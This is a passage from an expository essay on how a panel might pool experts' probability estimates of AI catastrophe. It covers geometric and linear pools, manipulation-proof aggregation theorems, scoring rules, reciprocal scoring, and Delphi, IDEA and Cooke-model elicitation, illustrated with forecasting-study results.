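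*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested an extremised geometric pool on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The extremised pool beat several widely used rules. The geometric pool without extremising also beat the plain average and the median.

Results from Metaculus support the same conclusion. The table covers 847 resolved yes/no questions, half of which had at least 78 forecasters. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower scores are better on both measures.

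| Rule | Brier, recent forecasts weighted more | Log, recent forecasts weighted more | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric pool | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Plain or weighted average | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The geometric pool scored best in every column, but giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores by more than changing the rule did. In a later comparison on 899 Metaculus questions, extremising each pool by roughly its best amount cut the geometric pool's Brier score to 0.111 and the average's to 0.112. Most of the geometric pool's advantage may therefore come from producing more extreme estimates, which helped because the crowd was too cautious. The amount of extremising was chosen with hindsight, and Metaculus forecasters became less underconfident after 2020, so a correction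 fitted to old questions could be too strong for new ones.

It is doubtful that these results carry over to a one-off catastrophe. Satopää and colleagues used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the tournament's questions as generally looking between a month and a year ahead. The organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would be between 10% and 90%. When all the estimates are in that range, the linear and geometric pools usually differ by no more than 3 percentage points, but they differ by almost 13 for the panel of five.

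Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to track records applies here too. If no catastrophe happens, a forecast of 0.1% gets a Brier score of 0.000001 and a forecast of 4% gets 0.0016, a tiny difference next to the gaps in the table. On Metaculus, about 36% of the questions in the later comparison resolved as yes, so both outcomes were common. The evidence gives good reason to prefer the geometric pool for a large crowd's everyday forecasts, but it can't show which rule is best for five people judging an unprecedented danger.

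### The dispute over averaging AI risk

Different averaging rules have produced very different estimates of AI risk from the same answers. In 2022, 42 people interested in the subject estimated the probability of each of six steps leading to a catastrophe in which an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity. An analyst built 5,000 composite forecasts by picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six together. The geometric pool of the composites was 1.6%, and the plain average was about 9.7%. Around half of the composites were below 3%, because one very low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are.

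Critics objected to the random mixing because people who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about others. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers gives a geometric pool of about 2.3% and a plain average of about 17.3%. The choice of pooling rule therefore changed the result much more than the mixing did.

Besides the results on ordinary questions, the main argument for the geometric pool is that very low estimates may contain real information. Suppose an outsider puts a risk at 10% and a well-informed insider puts it at one in 1,000. If the insider instead said one in 10,000, the plain average would stay at about 5%, while the geometric pool would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) similarly says that logarithmic pooling is a way to take experts seriously when they assign low probabilities.

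The case for the plain average is strong when the estimates come from rival models and only one can be right. Suppose one surveyor thinks a building has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another puts the chance at one in ten trillion. The geometric pool is about one in three million, low enough that staying the night would seem safe. But if the surveyors are equally likely to be right, the chance of collapse is about 25%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the plain average on these grounds, and adds that one unreliable source can move an average of log odds without limit.

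Expected utility supports the plain average in the same situation. With the utilities used earlier, proceeding is worth 10 − 100*p*. If each of the five members is equally likely to have the right model, the average of their expected utilities is −7.2, which is also what the formula gives at their average estimate of 17.2%. Using the average probability this way works only for quantities that change linearly with the probability. If two experts put a system's chance of failing each year at 10% and 0.1%, their expected times to failure are 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505. Averaging the probabilities first would give about 20 years.

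A comment under *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a counterexample. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and the tenth person puts it at one in ten. The plain average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. The tenth person is obviously wrong and shouldn't get equal weight.

Supporters of the geometric pool generally accept the plain average for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. They recommend the geometric pool for all-things-considered judgments, in which each person has already taken other views into account. AI experts' estimates fit neither description perfectly, but those in the adversarial collaboration look closer to competing models, since the two sides reasoned from different starting assumptions. That favours a linear pool, though not necessarily one with equal weights.

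If the other four panel members share the remaining weight equally, the linear pool falls below 10% only when E's weight is below about 6.5%, compared with 20% under equal weighting. In debating E's weight, the group would be debating how likely E is to be right, which is a clearer question than which kind of mean to use. A track record might help answer it.

If the panel chooses its rule after seeing the estimates, members can pick whichever rule gives the decision they already wanted. The panel should therefore settle the rule, the weights and how to treat zeros in advance. But members who know the formula can work out how far an exaggerated estimate would move the result.

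## Can any rule stop people from exaggerating their estimates?

Under the linear pool, D has a reason to exaggerate. The five estimates average 17.2%, and D could raise that average to D's own estimate of 20% by reporting 33.9%. The other members would have trouble spotting the lie, since many informed people sincerely hold estimates that high.

### A theorem about pooling rules

Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, proved that almost every pooling rule leaves openings like this. Let *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ be the members' probabilities and *F* the rule that turns them into the group's probabilities, *P* = *F*(*P*₁, …, *P*ₙ). Member *i* can manipulate the group's probability for an event *X* if *P*ᵢ(*X*) differs from *P*(*X*) and some false report would move *P*(*X*) in the direction of *P*ᵢ(*X*), with everyone else's reports unchanged. The definition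 covers opportunities to manipulate and makes no assumption about what members want. The theorem concerns three requirements:

- Non-manipulability: no member can ever manipulate the group's probability for any event.
- Consensus preservation: if all members report the same probabilities *Q*, then *F*(*Q*, …, *Q*) = *Q*.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member *i* for whom *F*(*P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *P*ᵢ whatever the others report.

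No rule meets all three requirements once the group has to give probabilities to three or more mutually exclusive outcomes, such as no catastrophe, a catastrophe from misuse and a catastrophe from loss of control. A rule can meet any two. The plain average fails only the first requirement, a rule that always gives the same answer fails only the second, and dictatorship fails only the third.

The proof first shows that a non-manipulable rule must satisfy eventwise independence, meaning that the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. Suppose E puts the total risk at 60%, and the group's total would be 15% if E attributed most of that risk to misuse but 20% if E attributed most of it to loss of control. If E actually thought misuse was the larger risk, E could pull the group's total towards 60% by pretending to think it was loss of control.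 Eventwise independence prevents this because the group's total can depend only on the members' totals, but the geometric pool violates it.

A rule that satisfies both eventwise independence and consensus preservation must be a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the members' probabilities. Consensus preservation requires the group to give an event zero probability when every member does so and they also agree about everything else. Eventwise independence makes their views on other events irrelevant, so the group must give the event zero probability whenever every member does. The rule must then be linear, by the theorem of Aczél, Wagner and McConway.

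In a weighted average, a member with weight *w* who changes their reported estimate by *d* changes the group's estimate by *w* × *d*. If *w* is between 0 and 1, a member who disagrees with the group can sometimes pull its estimate closer to their own by exaggerating. This incentive disappears only if *w* is 0, so that the member has no influence, or 1, so that the group's estimate is already the member's own. Since the weights add up to 1, removing the incentive for everyone requires giving one member all the weight, which makes that member a dictator.

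Relaxing consensus preservation doesn't help much. Dietrich and List show that the result still holds if the group must follow a consensus only when all its members are completely certain about everything.

### The exception for a single question

The theorem does not cover a single yes/no question, and there no one gains by exaggerating if the panel uses the median. The panel's median is C's 5%. A and B would like a lower figure, but either can change the median only by reporting more than 5%, which raises it. D and E would like a higher figure but can only lower it, and C already has the result C wants.

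This argument assumes that members have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each likes the result less the further it moves from their own estimate in either direction. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, worked out which rules give such members no reason to misreport when they report only their favourite value. If the rule must also be efficient and treat all members alike, it has to be a median of the members' reports, possibly with some fixed ballots added. There must be fewer fixed ballots than members, so a panel of five can have up to four.

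| Fixed ballots added to the panel's five reports | Median |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% | 20% |
| Four at 0% | 0.1% |
| Four at 100% | 60% |

Evenly spaced ballots like those in the second row make the largest possible gap between the result and the plain average as small as fixed ballots can, according to *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019). No member can gain by exaggerating under any of the four versions, yet two would have the panel proceed and two would have it decline. With four ballots at 100%, the result is always the highest estimate, so E's honest estimate decides the outcome. A panel that adopts a truthful rule must therefore still agree on the fixed ballots, and members who can guess one another's views will know which ballots favor them.

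The median also stops preventing exaggeration when people care more about the decision than the number. Suppose B still thinks the risk is 1% but, unlike the others, would accept no more than 0.5%. B therefore wants the panel to decline, and can make it do so by reporting 99%, which raises the median to 20%.

### Why medians fail with several outcomes

Suppose a smaller panel, J, K and L, divides the future into three outcomes.

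| Member | No catastrophe | Catastrophe from misuse | Catastrophe from loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| K | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| L | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The three medians add up to 60% instead of 100%. The panel would also contradict itself about the total risk. The medians for the two kinds of catastrophe add up to 40%, but the median of the members' own totals (40%, 80% and 80%) is 80%.

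Rescaling the medians to 100% gives each outcome a probability of one third and makes manipulation possible again. J thinks loss of control has a 20% chance, and can lower the group's estimate from 33% to 20% by reporting 40% for no catastrophe, 60% for misuse and 0% for loss of control. But this also raises the group's probability of misuse to 60%, when J thinks it is 20%. The total gap between J's beliefs and the group's across the three outcomes grows from 53 percentage points to 80, so J would tell this lie only if loss of control mattered far more to J than the other outcomes.

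Freeman and colleagues found rules that work for people who care only about that total gap. They studied how residents might divide a city budget, but they note that the mathematics also applies to probabilities. For each outcome, their method adds artificial ballots to the members' reports, one more ballot than there are members, and takes the median of them all. These ballots all start at zero, which makes every median zero, and then rise until the medians add up to 100%. For J, K and L, the result is one third for each outcome.

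A member cannot gain by lying to influence where the artificial ballots stop. The proof separates two effects of a false report. First, with the artificial ballots held fixed, the lie can only move each outcome's figure away from the member's true estimate or leave it unchanged. Second, the ballots shift to bring the total back to 100%, which may help the member, but never by more than the first effect hurt.

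Rules in this family differ in how they treat minorities. If 100 people are certain of one outcome and 99 are certain of another, the version that minimises the total gap between members' estimates and the result gives the first outcome 100%. Another version gives it about 50%, in proportion to its support, but sometimes picks a result when a different one would suit some members better and none worse. Freeman and colleagues proved that no rule in the family can be proportional and also avoid such results. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) shows that truthful rules exist outside the family, but they cannot offer better guarantees of fairness.

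*Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) takes a different approach, suited to outcomes with a natural order, such as the severity of a disaster. Suppose the three columns of J, K and L's estimates stood for no catastrophe, a catastrophe that humanity survives, and extinction. The panel takes the median at each threshold of severity instead of for each outcome. The members' probabilities of avoiding any catastrophe are 60%, 20% and 20%, so the median is 20%. Their probabilities of avoiding extinction are 80%, 80% and 40%, so the median is 80%. The group's estimate is therefore 20% for no catastrophe, 60% for a survivable one and 20% for extinction, which adds up to 100% without rescaling.

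No member can move the group's probability of crossing either threshold towards their own. This is useful if the group's decision depends on such a probability, as with the panel of five's 10% limit. But members can still manipulate the probability of the middle outcome. J could cut it from 60% to 30% by reporting 50% for no catastrophe and 50% for extinction, though this would raise the group's probability of extinction to 50%. The method also needs outcomes with an agreed order, which misuse and loss of control don't have. In this example, the result is exactly K's report, so J and L might feel ignored. Another version, by Laraki and Varloot, gives each member's view a share of the result.

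Dietrich and List suggest a partial solution for questions that break down into independent parts. A group could take the median estimate for each part and calculate the rest from those medians. Suppose three people estimate the chance that AI will outperform humans by 2040 at 20%, 50% and 80%, and the chance that nobody will know how to control it at 90%, 10% and 10%. The medians are 50% and 10%, so the group's estimate of the chance of both is 5%. Nobody can move either median closer to their own estimate by exaggerating. But the first person, whose own estimate for both is 18%, can raise the group's from 5% to 8% by reporting 80% instead of 20% on the first part. The group's decision would probably depend on this combined estimate.

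### Paying people to be accurate

Members who have an opportunity to manipulate the result don't always do so. Dietrich and List point out that a member also needs to know roughly what the others will report, work out which lie would help, and be willing to tell it. Discussion beforehand makes a false report more embarrassing, but it also reveals the other members' views. Keeping the reports secret until everyone has submitted one would have the opposite effects.

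Another approach is to reward accuracy. A proper scoring rule is a reward or penalty that a forecaster can expect to do best under by reporting exactly what they believe. The Brier score is an example. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but reports *r*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is smallest when *r* = *p*, and the second doesn't depend on the report. For E, who believes the probability is 60%, the expected penalty is 0.24 for an honest report and about 0.39 for a report of 99%. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between forecast and outcome would not be proper, because E would do best by reporting 100%.

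Prediction markets provide a similar incentive through trading. A contract might pay $1 if an event happens, so someone who thinks the event has a 60% chance should be willing to buy it for anything less than 60 cents. The price is then a rough estimate of the event's probability. Anyone who pushes the price away from their own estimate expects to lose money on those trades.

Neither prediction markets nor the Brier score can reward anyone after extinction. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless to its owner, so its price should be close to zero however worried traders are. The Brier score is designed to reward honest forecasts, but forecasters can be penalized only if humanity survives. The penalty for a forecast of *r* is then *r*², so they do best by reporting zero risk, whatever they believe.

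Bets on a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity could still be settled by the survivors, but a forecaster today might have to wait until 2100 to be paid. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) concludes that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Even when payment is possible, it has to outweigh what the forecaster could gain from the decision. A $100 prize is unlikely to stop someone from exaggerating if their company's future depends on the panel's answer.

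### Predicting what other people will say

Reciprocal scoring tries to avoid the wait for outcomes. The organisers divide forecasters with good track records into separate groups and ask each person to predict the median forecast of another group. The organisers can pay out as soon as all the forecasts are in. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, argue that if the other group is well informed and trying to find the truth, a forecaster's best prediction of its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

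Their own example shows how this could go wrong. Three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Once they settle on any of these answers, nobody gains by changing theirs. If everyone knows that at least one person will do the careful work, only 500 million remains stable. But this assumes that everyone expects careful work to produce the same answer.

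Karger and colleagues tested the method in an experiment with 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten outcomes less than four weeks ahead, such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases. One group could win prizes for low Brier-style scores, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which also covered how uncertain people were, the group scored against real outcomes did slightly better than the group scored against the panel.

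This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder on ordinary short-run questions. It is weak evidence about AI catastrophe, where careful work has not led people to the same answer. If the 2023 adversarial collaboration had paid its concerned participants to match the sceptics' final median, their best answer would have been 0.12%, whatever they believed. The method can also discourage people from using private information. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding some fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But a larger team won't help if its members see the same fact and interpret it differently.

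The 2022 persuasion tournament avoided part of this problem by asking participants both for their own forecasts and for their predictions of what experts and superforecasters would say. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the people who predicted others' answers best, as measured by a "reciprocal score", also tended to be less worried. The top fifth of AI experts by this score had a median estimate of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all AI experts. Giving high scorers more weight would have lowered the group's estimate a great deal, based on the answers of only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, which may only mean that they knew one another's opinions.

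A 2025 dispute over LEAP showed how easily a prediction about other people's answers can be mistaken for a probability of the event itself. An early survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best described what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute's report initially presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

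An expert's probability of rapid progress can differ from the share of the panel she expects to choose it. Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%. Different beliefs can also lead to the same answer. One expert might answer 50% because she thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and expects the panel to be unanimous either way, while another might answer 50% because he is certain the panel will split evenly.

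The institute had a sensible reason to ask about the panel's votes. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but the organisers will be able to score the forecasts by counting votes. After critics pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The correction could not show which question people had thought they were answering, and at least one forecaster said he had misread the question. The critics recommended asking separately for each person's own probability and for their prediction of the panel's votes. A group deciding about AI could do the same and pool only the personal probabilities, although no payment would then reward people for reporting them honestly.

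## Can structured elicitation or a track record show whose estimate should count?

A group that pools personal probabilities has to decide how to collect them and how much weight to give each one. Structured elicitation is a formal way of doing both, and engineers have used it since the 1970s for risks on which they have little data. Three of the main protocols, Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model, differ in whether experts talk to one another and whether everyone's answer counts equally.

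### Delphi and IDEA

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately, usually giving reasons. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, and the experts can revise their own. This repeats for a few rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful member to sway the others. The original aim was consensus, but many modern studies just report whatever spread remains.

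Hanea, McBride and colleagues point out in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that answers that converge over the rounds don't necessarily become more accurate. Greater accuracy seems to depend on experts seeing the reasoning behind the other answers. Even then, misunderstandings are hard to clear up if the experts can't ask questions.

The IDEA protocol therefore adds a conversation:

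1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate.
2. Discuss: the experts see one another's estimates and debate them with a facilitator, who encourages them to explain their differences and agree on what the question means.
3. Estimate: each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. Aggregate: the analyst combines the second estimates with a formula, usually giving everyone equal weight.

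In the IDEA protocol, each expert estimates an unknown quantity, such as the number of cyberattacks next year, by giving the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the range contains the truth. People are less overconfident when they state their own confidence than when they are asked for, say, a 90% range. The analyst can then rescale all the ranges to the same confidence level.

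IDEA drops the fourth question when it asks for the probability of an event. Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that the upper and lower bounds may then lack a clear meaning if the event can happen only once. Someone might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, with a plausible range of 1% to 20%, but no later observation could show that the range was too narrow.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model in the late 1980s to weight experts by their results on a test. The test usually has 10 to 15 calibration questions from the experts' own field, with answers that the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each unknown quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The expert should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 95% chance of being below the high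 one.

The three figures create four intervals. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the true values in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. If *s*ᵢ is the share that actually falls in each interval, *p*ᵢ is the share that should, and there are *N* questions, the analyst calculates

2*N* × the sum of *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ).

A chi-square test with three degrees of freedom turns this into a score called statistical accuracy. It is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so higher is better. A second score, information, measures how far the expert narrowed down the possible values, because someone who always gives very wide ranges can be statistically accurate while telling the group very little. The model weights each expert by the product of the two scores, and gives no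 weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff.

Suppose B, D and E from the panel of five answer ten calibration questions, and the cutoff is 0.05. The information scores here are invented.

| Member | True values in each interval | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 73% |
| D | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 27% |
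| E | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0% |

E's ranges were narrow and missed the true value six times out of ten. With equal weights, the three members' estimates of 1%, 20% and 60% average 27%. The test weights give 0.73 × 1% + 0.27 × 20% = 6.1%, which is low enough to proceed. If B and E had swapped scores, the weighted average would have been 49%.

A single question can also change the decision. If one more true value had fallen below B's low figure instead of just above it, B's statistical accuracy would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31. B and D would then have had almost equal weights, and the pooled risk would have been 10.3%, just over the panel's limit.

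### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared the two methods in 33 professional studies, on subjects such as ice sheets and invasive carp. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 32 of them. But this in-sample comparison favours performance weights, because it used the same questions to set the weights and to test the result.

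To make the test fairer, Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights doing better in at least 26 studies would be about 0.001.

The combined score multiplies accuracy by information, and performance weighting's advantage came from information. On questions not used to set the weights, it was less statistically accurate than equal weighting but about twice as informative. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, found the same pattern in a larger set of 49 studies. Performance weighting outperformed equal weighting in 42 of them, with an average statistical accuracy of 0.43 compared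 with 0.54. Narrower ranges are useful for many engineering decisions, but a group worried about a rare disaster might prefer wider ranges that miss the truth less often.

Earlier tests were less favourable. The decision researcher Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40. These tests involved removing one calibration question at a time, recalculating the weights and predicting the missing answer.

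Colson and Cooke argue that this method is biased against performance weights. They imagine a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert thinks it has an 80% chance of landing heads and another thinks 20%. Weighting them by past success treats them equally and gives a 50% chance of heads. If an analyst removes one tails result, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled chance of tails falls from 50% to 32%. Each removal shifts weight towards the expert who thought the removed result less likely. This is a good reason to discount the earlier tests, but it doesn't show that performance weights work.

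Other critics think lasting differences in skill are too hard to measure. In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2015) replied that one such critique had used none of the public data on how experts perform. Cooke and colleagues later tested whether differences in experts' scores were only luck by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel. If they were, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. Luck alone would produce a gap as large as the one they found less than about one time in a million.

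Cooke invented the model and co-wrote the most favourable evaluations, so tests by other people are valuable. *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, by Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, applied it to 58 people's forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. Compared with equal weights, performance weights narrowed the groups' ranges but made little difference to statistical accuracy. The gain was modest even though the test was in-sample, and Hemming and colleagues warn that a gain is not guaranteed in other cases.

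The evidence for performance weights is fairly strong for measurable quantities in fields with good test questions. AI catastrophe isn't such a field, and the main expert studies of AI risk have not used them.

### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent Delphi study of AI risk, with 272 participants from 37 countries. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. In later rounds they saw the earlier distributions and other participants' anonymous reasons, and could revise their answers.

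The participants gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of at least 10% of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies took no new measures.

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophic harm within five years |
|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

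Participants also considered a scenario with practical, cost-effective safety measures. Five of the 24 risks, including environmental harm and unemployment, still had a chance above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

The Delphi study's definition of "catastrophic" covers much smaller disasters than the 2022 persuasion tournament's. It includes any disaster that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or a global loss of privacy, while the tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. The tournament's AI experts gave an estimate of 0.35% for 2030, about one sixtieth of the Delphi study's figure for dangerous capabilities. The different definitions alone could explain much of this gap. Adding up the estimates for the Delphi study's 24 risks would also be a mistake, because the risks overlap and a single disaster could involve several of them.

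The main article gives no figures for how far the estimates moved between rounds, so it can't show whether the feedback changed people's minds. It reports that disagreement about severity was greatest over the probability of catastrophic outcomes. Saeri and colleagues formally tested for consensus on who is most exposed to the risks and who should address them, requiring at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale. They applied no such test to the probabilities.

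The headline result of 18 risks out of 24 therefore comes from averages and doesn't show that experts agree. These averages are linear pools, which high estimates can dominate. If a fifth of the experts said 50% and the rest said 0.5%, the average would be 10.4%, although four out of five thought a catastrophe very unlikely.

### From test scores to cyber risk

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used IDEA for a narrower question. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of an AI model. They told the experts to assume a 25% chance of success without AI, then showed them five hacking tasks of increasing difficulty from the Cybench benchmark. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the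 hardest the model could solve.

The experts thought the AI models of the time would raise the chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve nearly all the benchmark's tasks would raise it to 40–65%. Only seven people answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misunderstood. The experts had 15 minutes for each task, including discussion.

Unlike the Delphi article, this one lists the estimates that its two groups of experts gave before and after discussion. For the fourth task, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the experts' estimates changed as follows:

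| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% | 52% to 58% |
| B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% | 33.5% to 33% |

Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups from 18 percentage points to 25. Group A reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B thought benchmark puzzles were too tidy to show much about the work of building real malware. Anyone who saw only one group might have taken its agreement as a sign that the experts had found the answer. With five people, this is only an illustration, but it shows why a protocol should use several groups and report their results separately.

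*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to whole attacks. It estimates the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack. A computer simulation combines these into a range of possible losses. These quantities are easier to discuss than a single figure for AI risk, and real attacks provide some evidence about them. The paper doesn't claim the method works for harms that build up gradually across society, such as disruption to jobs.

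Few people know both AI and a field such as cybercrime well, so the method also uses language models as simulated experts, after comparing their estimates with those of human experts. The comparison can show that a model answers as experts do, but not that either is right about an unprecedented catastrophe. Simulated experts also disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 exercise, the highest of four models' forecasts for 2050 was five times the lowest, so the choice of model could matter as much as the choice of human experts. Asking one model to play a hundred experts might not help, because all hundred would draw on the same training.

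### Does near-term accuracy identify better judges of catastrophe?

The persuasion tournament is the most direct test so far, although only 38 of its 172 questions, on subjects including AI, weapons and climate technology, had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so pooling helped much more than picking the right group would have.

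The experts did better on AI. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
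| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. We could use this result to rescale each group's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, as in the earlier example of a reassuring test result. Treating the four outcomes as independent would give the experts about 65 times the superforecasters' weight, but they aren't independent, since a general speed-up in AI would affect them all. Treating the four as a single typical result would give the experts about 2.8 times the weight.

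The choice of weights changes the risk estimate. The two groups' medians for an AI catastrophe by 2100, 12% and 2.13%, average 7.1% with equal weights. The cautious reweighting gives 9.4%, and the extreme one gives 11.9%, which is above the panel's limit of 10%.

However, these questions tested how well people predicted AI's abilities, and someone could predict those correctly and still be wrong about whether they will lead to disaster. Across all 38 questions, participants' accuracy barely correlated with how worried they were about long-term risks, so selecting the most accurate forecasters would not have favoured either side.

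The AI results are more useful for deciding whose forecasts of the speed of AI progress should count. In the 2026 expert survey, estimates of the risk depended heavily on that speed. A panel could give the better AI forecasters extra weight on how fast AI will advance, weight everyone equally on how dangerous each speed would be, and then combine the two sets of estimates. This would still leave the larger dispute, about what powerful AI would do, to people with no tested advantage.

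### Who picks the experts, the questions and the definitions?

All three protocols limit how much one loud participant can sway the discussion. They do less to limit the influence of the people who set up the study, because much of the result depends on choices those people make before anyone gives an estimate.

The Delphi study's organisers invited 826 people from a database and through other participants' recommendations, and 163 took part. About 40% of participants instead came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Participants also rated only the risks they said they knew about, and people often specialise in a danger because it concerns them. Only 4% of those who named their type of employer worked at a leading AI company. Including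 more company staff might have lowered the averages, but those staff would have had a financial interest in the outcome.

The organisers also chose what counted as a catastrophe. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after pilot tests because some of the harms already exceeded $10 billion a year. The change was sensible, but the original threshold would probably have produced much higher estimates for what would still have been called a catastrophe.

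In Cooke's model, whoever writes the calibration questions has a similar power. The tournament's experts did better at forecasting AI benchmarks, while the superforecasters' median forecasts were closer on two climate technologies, the cost of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air. On both subjects, the experts had expected faster progress. A test about AI would therefore favour the experts, who were more worried about AI risk, while a test about climate technology would favour the superforecasters. AI seems the more relevant subject, but Hemming and colleagues note that relevance can be a matter of judgement, and that nobody knows how much a calibration question can differ from the real one before it stops predicting performance on it.

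Cooke's model can also give one person complete control. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the performance-weighted result was the best expert's own answer. By the test described earlier, that expert had captured the result, though they did so by scoring best on the test questions. A group that cares mainly about accuracy might accept this for a volcano or a fishery. It would be much harder to justify for AI, where the test questions would be about something else.

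The calibration test doesn't stop experts from lying on the main question either. The scoring rewards honesty only on questions whose answers the analyst will learn. In the worked example, B earned 73% of the weight, so a false answer from B could move the panel's estimate far more than under equal weighting. Keeping the weights secret until everyone has answered would make such a lie harder to plan. A biased design would be easier to spot if both camps nominated experts and calibration questions, and if the analyst also published the result under equal weights.

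## Why does combining beliefs conflict with respecting what everyone prefers?

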